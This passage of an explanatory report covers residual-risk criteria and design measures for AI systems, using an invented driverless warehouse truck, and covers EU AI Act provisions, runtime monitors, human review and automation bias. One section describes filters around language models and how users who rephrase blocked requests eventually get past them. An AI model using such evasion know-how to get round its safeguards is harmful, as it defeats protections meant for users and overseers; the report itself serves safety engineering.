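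- *Controllability* runs from C1, where at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, through C2, where at least 90% could, to C3, where fewer could.

The standard combines the grades in a table equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

ISO 26262 doesn't cover warehouse trucks, but its method can be applied to a fault that disables the truck's brakes. A crushing injury is S3, and the truck meets people on every shift, which is E4. If nine people in ten get out of the way, as in the invented estimate, controllability is exactly at the limit for C2 and the result is level C. If slightly fewer do, it is level D. Nobody is likely to know this share precisely, so the grade depends heavily on judgement. A driverless vehicle has no driver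 to correct the fault, so the judgement is about whether people nearby can avoid the harm.

### Where risk matrices mislead

A *risk matrix* is a table with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red, and a team uses the colours to decide which risks to deal with first. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists uses ranging from terrorism risk analysis to highway construction, and notes that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

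Cox found that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many hazards with very different risks end up in the same cell, as the wide band for "remote" suggests. A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a team measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale in the middle. It rates a hazard as low if it is in the lower half of both scales, and as medium if it is in the upper half of one. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is then rated medium, and one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low. But multiplying probability by severity gives 0.035 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the "low" risk is four times the "medium" one.

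This happens most easily when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, which is common. Cox concluded that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Even a carefully designed risk matrix has limits. According to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining the mathematics, the colours agree with the underlying numbers only under certain conditions. The column for the rarest events extends down to a probability of zero, so even its most severe cell contains some risks that are practically nil. A consistent matrix therefore can't colour that cell red, even though a team would put a very unlikely catastrophe there.

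Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from risk matrices, but argues that matrices help a workshop produce timely results, keep participants on track and prompt discussions that can be more useful than the rating itself. These are mostly benefits of having a structured meeting, and a team could get many of them by discussing numbers instead.

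*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment that uses value ranges, ratio scales and probability distributions. On a ratio scale, 4 is twice as much as 2, but on an ordinal scale it is only a higher rank, so the product of ranks that FMEA uses as its risk priority number has no clear meaning. The range from 50-fold to 800-fold for the truck is a simple version of what the paper recommends, and it is more useful to a designer than a red cell in a matrix. A matrix is a poor basis for deciding that a risk is acceptable, though it may still be a reasonable way to decide which hazards to investigate first when there is no data on them at all.

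### Four rules for acceptable risk

Safety engineers mainly use four rules to set a criterion such as the truck's 10⁻⁷. ISO 21448 mentions all four as possible sources of a criterion without recommending one.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Employers can stop only when a further measure would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combines this with an upper limit for workers of roughly a one in 1,000 chance of death a year. It usually doesn't ask for further reductions when the chance is below one in a million.

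To apply the rule to the truck, suppose it lasts ten years and preventing an injury is worth €100,000. Without further measures, the truck will cause 0.8 injuries over its life. A measure that removed nearly all of this risk would be worth almost €80,000, so a provider could hardly refuse one that cost €5,000. Once the truck meets the criterion, the expected number of injuries falls to 0.004, worth €400. Another €5,000 measure would cost more than twelve times its benefit, so the provider could reasonably stop. ALARP thus requires cheap improvements even when the risk is already low. But the result depends on the value placed on preventing an injury and on which measures the provider has thought of, so an outsider can't easily check it.

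French railways traditionally require that a new system be, overall, *at least as good as the existing one*. This rule prevents safety from getting worse, but it allows too much risk when the existing system is unsafe. Suppose forklifts with human drivers used to injure five people a year in the warehouse. Fifty driverless trucks without any further measures would injure four a year, so they would pass, although each truck carries 200 times the risk that the provider's criterion allows. The rule also can't be applied to a system that does something new, because there is no existing system to compare it with.

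The risk of automated driving is usually compared with that of human driving. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving asked for fewer harms than human drivers cause, which engineers call a positive risk balance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, that of careful and competent human drivers. It is higher because an average over all drivers includes those who are drunk or exhausted.

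A comparison of totals can also hide who gets hurt. The forklift drivers may have hit all sorts of people, while the people the network fails to detect are mostly those in dark coats. The total falls from five to four, but workers in the unheated part of the warehouse, who wear coats, could be worse off. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, argues that whether a remaining risk is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. It adds that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while people may tolerate a fairly frequent failure if its effects are contained and easy to repair.

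The last rule is a *fixed ceiling*. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a German rule that starts from the death rate of the age group with the lowest natural risk, about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. It derives this figure from accident data on existing vehicles, so a ceiling can itself be a comparison with human drivers. The truck's criterion uses the same number but is stricter, because it counts every injury.

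A ceiling is easy to check, but the unit again matters. At 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, 50 trucks that each run 4,000 hours a year cause 0.02 injuries a year. If 100 people work among them, each faces a chance of about one in 5,000 a year. If the warehouse doubles the number of trucks, each worker's risk doubles, even though every truck still meets its criterion. A ceiling on the risk to each person would account for this. It wouldn't give the provider any reason to make a cheap improvement once the risk was below the limit, so it makes sense to combine a ceiling with ALARP, as British practice does. Comparisons with human operators are more useful as a check than as the only rule.

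### What Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires

Article 9(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on other measures. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

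The article doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides, at least at first, because it runs the risk management system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for providers of hiring systems. It asks them how they define "acceptable residual risk" and why each remaining risk meets that definition.

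Lawyers disagree about whether a provider may consider the cost of reducing a risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, trace the Act's wording through its drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The phrase came from the rules on medical devices, but the proposal left out their condition that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text has neither phrase, so both sides can find support in it.

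Medical device regulation shows why the difference matters. ISO 14971 had treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, and in 2010 the Commission objected. ISO then clarified that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce all risks without considering economics. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the industry group for notified bodies, which certify the devices, reported that it had become unclear when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Cost-benefit analysis therefore probably continued under the strict rule, though some of it became harder to see.

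Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final Article 9(5) as an ALARP rule, under which providers may stop when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This reading is workable, but Article 9(5) doesn't mention cost or disproportion. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", a phrase that remains in Article 15, as a synonym for ALARP, although the Commission rejected that equation for medical devices. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. If the strict reading is right, a provider whose truck already meets its criterion might still have to add a €5,000 measure that prevents 0.004 injuries, just because it is feasible.

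### Who should set the criterion?

The draft European standard leaves acceptable levels of risk to the provider. CEN-CENELEC divide the work into a management policy for establishing acceptance criteria, a process for setting and updating the criteria for individual residual risks, and another process for the overall residual risk. An informative annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. Accident records, for example, could serve as such evidence, but they can only show how much risk people live with now, and someone must still judge whether that much is acceptable.

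There are good reasons to leave the criteria to providers. No single figure could cover everything from trucks to exam scoring, and the provider usually knows the system and its use best. Reducing one risk can also increase another. For example, a provider may need to collect more personal data to check whether its system discriminates, which increases the risk to privacy. Makers of medical devices have long set their own criteria under ISO 14971, and developers of the largest general-purpose models set their own risk thresholds.

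One objection is that the provider gains from a lenient criterion while others bear the risk. Gasiola and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "risk hacking" and expect it to result in systems being classified below their true risk. A company that makes warehouse trucks also has no special standing to decide how many injuries warehouse workers should accept. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that judging acceptability always involves values, so they want regulators to provide detailed guidance or be involved, and the people affected to have meaningful input.

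The case for letting providers set the criteria mainly shows that criteria have to differ between uses, not that each provider should choose alone. For products like the truck, where injuries can be counted and accident data exist, a regulator or a committee for that product could set a ceiling, much as the EU has done with its indicative figure for automated driving. Providers would still have to decide how far below it they could reasonably go. This solution isn't available for harms that nobody knows how to count.

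### Fundamental rights

The AI Act's definition of risk also has to work for fundamental rights. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), warns that AI can affect these rights profoundly, especially where it helps to decide who receives public benefits or asylum. The most common way to combine probability and severity is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each possible event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

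Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The first difficulty is measuring severity. Courts do sometimes put a price on a violated right, as when an EU court in *Bindl v Commission* awarded €400 to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But when the Commission assessed the likely impact of the AI Act, it concluded that it couldn't express effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights from less to more serious instead, as courts do when they weigh one right against another. Ranks are reasonable for comparing cases, but they can't go into the formula, for the same reason that they cause problems in a risk matrix.

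Adding up harms also hides how they are distributed, which can matter legally. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 20 of 1,000 suitable applicants. If the errors fall evenly, every group has an error rate of 2%. But if 10 of the 20 belong to an ethnic minority with only 50 applicants, that group's error rate is 20%, and everybody else's is about 1%. The expected risk is the same in both cases if each wrongful rejection counts equally, but in the second case the program may be discriminating unlawfully. Teichmann argues that systematic discrimination of this kind would probably be an unacceptable residual risk however well the program performs overall, and notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for bias or intrusions on privacy.

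Benefits to others are just as hard to include. *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, Prinzie's post on an EU forum for standards experts, gives the example of a student whom an AI system wrongly excludes from a course. The system's benefits typically can't compensate for violating the student's right to education. Prinzie writes that many methods exist for setting acceptable risks to health and safety but are lacking for fundamental rights, and asks for suggestions. The only reply recommends combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and points to a draft on network management. A forum thread is weak evidence, but CEN-CENELEC's draft also handles the matter in an informative annex, which contains no binding requirements.

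Gasiola and colleagues propose a *severity-first* approach. The assessor first judges how seriously a system could interfere with a right, and estimates the probability only if the severity is above a threshold. They find the same order in the Act, which bans some practices, such as most real-time facial recognition by police in public places, regardless of how often harm would result. An assessment based only on expected risk would rate a very serious but very unlikely violation as a small risk.

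Starting with severity can filter out small harms that reach many people. A single social media post may affect a user's mental health very slightly, for instance, while thousands add up to serious harm. Gasiola and colleagues describe this problem in their discussion of probability. An assessor could reduce it by judging the combined severity of everything a system does to a person over a year, instead of judging one interaction at a time. Their proposal is also mainly about how regulators sort systems into risk classes. A provider judging the residual risk of one hiring program still needs to decide which interferences it would never accept, whatever their probability, and how often it would tolerate the rest.

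## Which design measures lower the risk?

With the invented figures for the warehouse truck, the provider has to cut the risk 200-fold, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour to 10⁻⁷. It could retrain the network, add a sensor, slow the truck down, keep people away from it or put up a warning sign. Safety standards prescribe the order in which to consider these options.

### Why safer design comes first

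The *hierarchy of risk control* puts safer design first, then protective measures such as guards, and information for users last. Design comes first because, according to an older edition of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, measures built into the machine are likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be bypassed (extract on the Accuris website). The later edition kept the hierarchy (ISO, 2010).

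Only the first step, changing the design itself, can remove a hazard altogether. A conveyor in a closed shaft can't run anybody over, even if the staff are tired or careless. A guard works only if somebody closes it, and a sign works only if people read and obey it every time. Typical examples of the first step from IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, are reducing the driving energy, lowering the voltage, using harmless substances, and feeding the machine automatically so that people approach it less often.

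Learned components are hard to place in the three-step hierarchy. Better training is a design change, but it doesn't remove the hazard, because the network may still fail to detect a person. ISO/IEC TR 5469 places safety functions in the second step and offers no method for AI in the other two. It therefore helps to compare measures for an AI system by how well each one still works if the model is wrong.

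### Removing the function or narrowing its conditions

The most reliable measure is to avoid using AI where it could hurt somebody. The warehouse could install a conveyor, or run the truck only at night when the building is empty. A shop could let a language model read a customer's orders but give it no access to refunds. Such measures remove some of the system's function, so a provider may prefer to keep it and narrow the operational design domain.

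In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive such limits for a self-parking car. They use a fault tree to trace the causes of a collision with a pedestrian, then turn those causes into measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed. A decision tree then refines the limits using simulated drives. In operation, software compares sensor readings with these conditions and calculates how much to trust the object detector.

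An engineer needs to check learned limits. One published rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light and fog. Another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light and fog if it isn't raining too hard. It is difficult to see why driving faster would be safer, so the second rule may only reflect which drives the simulator happened to produce.

A limit also works only if the system can detect when it has crossed it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network's operating domain requires clear daylight and no fog, but the data contained no information about weather, so their domain monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. Similarly, a cheap light meter could keep the truck out of dim aisles,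 but the truck has no instrument that can detect a crouching worker.

### Limiting speed, force and authority

A vehicle's kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts each to a quarter. People also have more time to get out of the way. In the risk estimate for the truck, driving slower would reduce the share of misses that injure somebody. If that share fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, the risk would be 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour, which is still 100 times too high. The warehouse would also move fewer pallets, and a heavy truck can crush somebody even at walking pace.

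A *supervisor*, a simple program that restricts what the AI may do, can apply limits that depend on the situation. Suppose the truck can brake with deceleration *a* and has a free distance *d* ahead. The supervisor lets the AI choose any speed *v* for which

v² / 2a < d

With braking at 2 m/s², the speed limit is 4 m/s when 4 metres are free and 2 m/s when 1 metre is free, ignoring reaction time. Control engineers use *barrier functions* to prove that a system under such a rule stays within a safe region, given stated assumptions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI ends up behaving like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. The proof also assumes that *d* is correct. If the distance comes from the same network that failed to detect the worker, the supervisor will treat the aisle as free.

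Designers can lower the risk from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, by limiting their authority, for example with read-only access or a spending cap. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests three measurements that could support a functional safety analysis: how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether somebody can interrupt it. A spending cap works even when the model is wrong, while a confirmation step also depends on the person who approves the action.

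### A conventional safety function around the AI

The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes a typical protection system in which a sensor detects an unsafe condition, such as overspeed, and the electronics put the machine into a safe state, for example by cutting power to the motor. A self-check can trigger a second switch-off if part of the protection system breaks. The system still has some probability of failing when needed.

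A rule-based monitor can be built around an AI controller and given the power to overrule it. Engineers can develop the monitor under existing standards because it has no learned components. It requires extra hardware, and its simple rule will sometimes stop the machine when a more capable controller would have correctly let it continue. The monitor also needs a safe state to switch the machine to, such as a standstill, which a truck can usually reach but an aircraft in flight can't.

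*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this arrangement to refuelling ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, an AI system estimates the leakage rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional shutdown closes the valves when the hydrogen becomes concentrated enough to burn. On data from an experimental channel rather than a ship, the forecasts had a mean error of about 0.018 in concentration, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. The shutdown still works if a forecast is wrong, provided the operators haven't come to rely on the forecast so heavily that they ignore other signs of a leak.

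### Gates and a scanner for the truck

The truck's provider considers two measures. The figures here are again invented. Gates keep people out of the aisles while trucks are running and cut encounters by a factor of 100. A laser scanner stops the truck when something is in its path, whatever the network has detected, and fails 1 time in 100.

The gates alone reduce the risk to 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, twice the criterion. Adding the scanner reduces it to 2 × 10⁻⁹, but only if the scanner's failures are independent of the network's, and they may not be. A stack of pallets can hide a crouching worker from both the camera and the scanner, and a very dark coat may reflect little laser light. When a single cause defeats several components at once, the failure is called a *common-cause failure*.

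Suppose a share *c* of the network's misses also defeats the scanner, and the scanner fails at its usual rate *q* in the rest. The scanner then fails in the following share of the network's misses:

c + (1 − c) × q

If *c* is 1 in 10 and *q* is 1 in 100, this is 0.109, or about 1 in 9 instead of 1 in 100.

| Measures | Independent failures | 1 in 10 misses also defeats the scanner |
|---|---|---|
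| Gates only | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Scanner only | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gates and scanner | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The scanner without the gates misses the criterion on either assumption, because the truck needs a 200-fold reduction and a device that fails 1 time in 100 can provide at most a 100-fold reduction. With both the scanner and the gates, the truck meets the criterion on either assumption, even at the pessimistic end of the earlier estimate, which called for an 800-fold reduction.

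Buying a better scanner would hardly help if the two devices share causes of failure. A scanner that failed only 1 time in 1,000 would lower the figure from 0.109 to 0.101. The provider would lower the risk more by reducing the shared causes, for example by mounting the scanner where it can detect what is behind the pallets.

The gates can fail too, if someone props one open. They also change which people the truck is likely to encounter. The few still in the aisles may be mechanics kneeling beside a broken-down truck, and the network detects them less well than the average pedestrian. With shared failures, a miss rate about five times higher would use up the margin.

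### Redundancy and diversity

The scanner is an example of *redundancy*, meaning a second component can do the job if the first fails. Redundant learned components need *diversity*, because two copies of a network make the same mistakes. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists ways to achieve diversity, including using separate development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. Each adds cost, and none guarantees independence. For example, two teams that collect images in the same summer will probably both have too few images of people in winter coats.

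The rule for combining the outputs also affects the risk. A truck that brakes when either component detects a person will miss fewer people but make more unnecessary stops than one that brakes only when both do.

The draft of TR 5469 that Egawa and Mariani presented reserved redundant AI for cases with neither a safe backup nor safe limits. The published report lists the three approaches side by side and allows combinations. The draft's order seems better, because it is difficult to show that learned components are independent of each other, and a simple backup doesn't depend on another network being right.

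### What follows from TR 5469's classes and levels

TR 5469 combines its three technology classes with usage levels to show which measures an AI component needs. At levels A1 to C, existing standards are enough for class I. Class II also needs measures such as further testing or the architectures described above, and class III still lacks adequate methods. At level D, where the AI can't affect the safety function, existing standards are enough for any class.

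A single component can contain parts of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely class II or III. If engineers can analyse and verify what the model has learned, they may be able to treat it as class I too.

Providers have an interest in claiming level D. Flehmig and colleagues claim it for their hydrogen forecasts because the shutdown is independent, but level C looks like the better fit. The forecasts are meant to let operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The level matters because the scheme allows a model to keep learning in use only at level D.

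The truck's provider might similarly want to call the scanner the safety function and put the network at level C. TR 5469 includes in that level AI whose failure isn't critical to reaching an acceptable risk. To test this, suppose the network misses everybody. With the gates, the truck meets 0.02 people an hour, the scanner misses 1 in 100 of them, and 1 in 10 of those is injured:

0.02 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour

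This is the same risk as before the provider took any measures. The provider therefore needs the network's detections to meet the criterion, and level A1 is the more accurate classification. To leave the network out of the calculation, the provider would need a scanner that failed no more than once in 20,000 encounters.

### Runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* checks an AI component during operation and triggers a safe reaction when it detects a possible failure. The system may stop, switch to a backup or continue with restrictions, such as a lower speed. Every monitor has to balance missed failures against false alarms. Too many false alarms disrupt the work, and an unnecessary emergency stop can be dangerous if it makes a load slide off.

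In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor based on a written rule. Whenever a pedestrian was within 30 metres of a simulated car, the car's detection network had to detect the person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The network broke this rule in 31 of 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these violations. In the other two, the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule didn't cover.

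The monitor's 94% detection rate is less impressive because Yang and Wang used the same rule to define failures and to detect them. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, a truck making 100 trips a day would stop unnecessarily three or four times. False alarms seem more likely in rain or glare, but the 3.6% figure covers only ordinary runs.

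This type of monitor is good at detecting that a person has disappeared. In one run, glare caused the network to stop detecting a pedestrian for 12 images, and the monitor reacted because it had been tracking that person. It would probably also help with the worker who crouches after the truck has stopped, but it would be much less useful for a worker who was already crouching when the truck arrived. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a detector that misses an object may produce no candidate detection, leaving no confidence score to check.

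Other monitors learn to recognize failure. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes one for robots controlled by a learned model. The monitor keeps adjusting its alarm threshold after deployment. In simulation, it raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful episodes, but the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions in the robot's surroundings drifted at once.

The monitor's performance depends heavily on which episodes it learns from. It flagged 94% of failing episodes when it updated its threshold only after successes, with false alarms at 8%. Updating after every episode reduced false alarms to 0.5% but also reduced detection to 29%. A monitor that learns from failures can apparently come to treat them as normal. If such a monitor served as a diagnostic inside a safety system, it would be at level A2 in TR 5469's scheme, which doesn't allow learning in use.

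### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network tends to be less reliable on inputs unlike those in its training data, so a monitor can reject unfamiliar inputs before or while the network processes them, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. Dario and colleagues built a simple version for the runway images. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the image is) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training data. If each of the four tests excluded 1% of normal images, the monitor could reject up to 4% of them. It would be of little use for the truck, because one worker in a dark coat hardly changes the overall brightness of an image.

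More sophisticated detectors still make many errors on hard cases. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 of them with several image classifiers on a set of unfamiliar images. When the threshold was set to identify 95% of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images correctly, every combination of detector and classifier got at least 64.4% of the other group wrong. One classifier's error rate averaged 21.2% on other datasets but was 65.0% on this one, so a provider can't assume that a benchmark result will carry over to a particular warehouse.

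A single overall score can hide this weakness. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, shows that an AUROC above 90% doesn't guarantee few false positives at the strict settings that safety applications need. One detector had a false-positive rate of 57.6% for cigarette butts, which people could easily tell apart from the familiar objects.

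Better detection of unfamiliar images wouldn't catch every failure, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. For this reason, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict directly whether an object detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision model and raises an alarm when the two don't match.

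The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. When the new monitor was set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. With three conventional methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the figure was only about 65%. The new monitor helped less in rain, snow and fog, where it raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unusual settings, most of them artistic, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, although the paper's conclusion gives 85% for new settings too.

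Predicting failures therefore looks more promising than detecting unfamiliarity, but the effect is small by functional safety standards. The monitor cut the share of people missed in accepted images by slightly more than half, while the truck needs a 200-fold reduction. False alarms are also a problem. If the truck's camera took ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean one every two seconds on average. The provider could require several alarms in a row before the truck stops, but the truck would then react later to a real person.

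### Better training data

The most direct response to the dark coat problem is to collect more images of crouching workers in dark coats and retrain the network. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. Developers can also alter existing images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, so that the network depends less on details that don't matter. *Adversarial training* trains the network on images with the small disturbances that mislead it most.

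Collecting and labelling images costs money. Retraining can also cause new errors, so the provider has to repeat the tests afterwards. The images must also match the conditions of use. Dario and colleagues compared an existing set of 12,212 runway images with the aircraft's intended approach path and found that only about 64% of the images fell within that path.

Without gates or a scanner, the truck would meet its criterion only if training cut the network's miss rate from 1 person in 10,000 to no more than 1 in 2 million. The developers would then need an enormous test to demonstrate that rate. TR 5469 therefore recommends an architecture that can tolerate failures over improving the AI alone. Better data is still worthwhile because it reduces how often the other measures have to act.

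### Filters for language models

A provider can put filters around a language model. An *input filter* checks each request before the model receives it and blocks harmful ones, such as requests for help making a weapon. An *output filter* checks the answer before the user sees it, so it can also catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. Either filter can be a list of rules or another trained model. Filters add delay and use more computing power, and they sometimes block legitimate work, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

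When harmful requests are rare, most blocked requests will be harmless even if the filter is good. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them but also blocks 1% of the others. It will block 95 harmful requests and nearly 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter would catch a few more harmful requests but could block thousands more harmless ones.

A filter and the model it protects can also have common-cause failures. If the filter is a similar language model, the same disguised wording may fool both. A filter based on different training data or on fixed rules may fail on different requests, but this has to be tested, as with the truck's scanner.

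Unlike the scanner, which workers don't try to evade, a filter also has to handle users who rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who made 14 attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider can make this harder by suspending accounts after repeated blocked requests. It can also limit the damage, even if the filter misses a request, by giving the model access only to the tools and data the task requires.

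## What can procedures and human oversight add?

Information and training come last in the hierarchy of risk control because they depend on people, as do other procedures such as a check by a second person. Providers still need procedures because somebody has to maintain the scanner, notice when the network performs worse and decide whether an update is safe to install.

### A rule instead of gates

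Suppose the warehouse finds the gates too expensive and instead tells its workers to stay out of the aisles while trucks are running. As before, all figures for the truck are invented. If the rule prevents 90% of encounters, the risk before counting the scanner falls from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour. If compliance slips and the rule prevents only 70%, the risk is 6 × 10⁻⁶. Both figures are above the criterion of 10⁻⁷.

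| Measure | Without the scanner | With the scanner, independent failures | With the scanner, 1 in 10 misses also defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Rule, 90% compliance | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rule, 70% compliance | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the rule and the scanner, the truck meets its criterion only if the scanner's failures are independent of the network's. If they aren't, the warehouse needs more than 95% compliance with the rule.

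A drop from 90% to 70% triples the risk, because the share of encounters that the rule fails to prevent rises from 10% to 30%. As with the gates, the people still in the aisles may be harder to detect than average, since many will have gone in to pick something up.

The provider can write the rule into the *instructions for use*, but only the warehouse can enforce it. Instructions are more useful if they explain the system's limits. "The truck may not detect a crouching person in dark clothing" gives a shift supervisor a reason to keep people out, while "use with care" doesn't. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations Complete Guide* adds that a deployer can't use the instructions as an excuse if they are clearly inadequate for its own use, and should ask the provider for better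 ones.

Training can explain the rule and show workers how the network fails. But people often break safety rules because their work requires it, and training doesn't change that. The warehouse would probably gain more by scheduling manual picking for hours when the trucks are parked, so that nobody has a reason to enter the aisles while the trucks are moving.

### How well do reviewers catch errors?

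For AI that gives advice, the most common procedure is human review. A doctor, recruiter or loan officer sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. Review makes the system safer only if the reviewer notices and corrects the AI's errors. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them, makes reviewers less likely to do so.

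*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

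The very experienced radiologists removed slightly less than half of the AI's errors, and the inexperienced ones removed a fifth. Both groups reduced errors less than twofold, while the truck needs a 200-fold reduction. The AI's suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, so these figures don't carry over directly to a hospital. But reviewers could become even less watchful if errors were rarer.

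Training people to use AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the other half (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI.

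The comparison group received error-free AI advice, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong advice, not whether physicians would do better without AI. Every group took the course, so the trial didn't measure the course's effect, and the course may have helped somewhat.

Reviewers also have difficulty preventing discrimination by AI systems. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. A University of Washington study with 528 participants, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, also found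 that people screening job applicants mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when it was moderate.

A recruiter who sees one application at a time can't tell that the AI rejects one group more often than another, but someone who regularly compares rejection rates between groups could. For this kind of harm, a monthly check of those rates is likely to work better than asking every recruiter to be vigilant.

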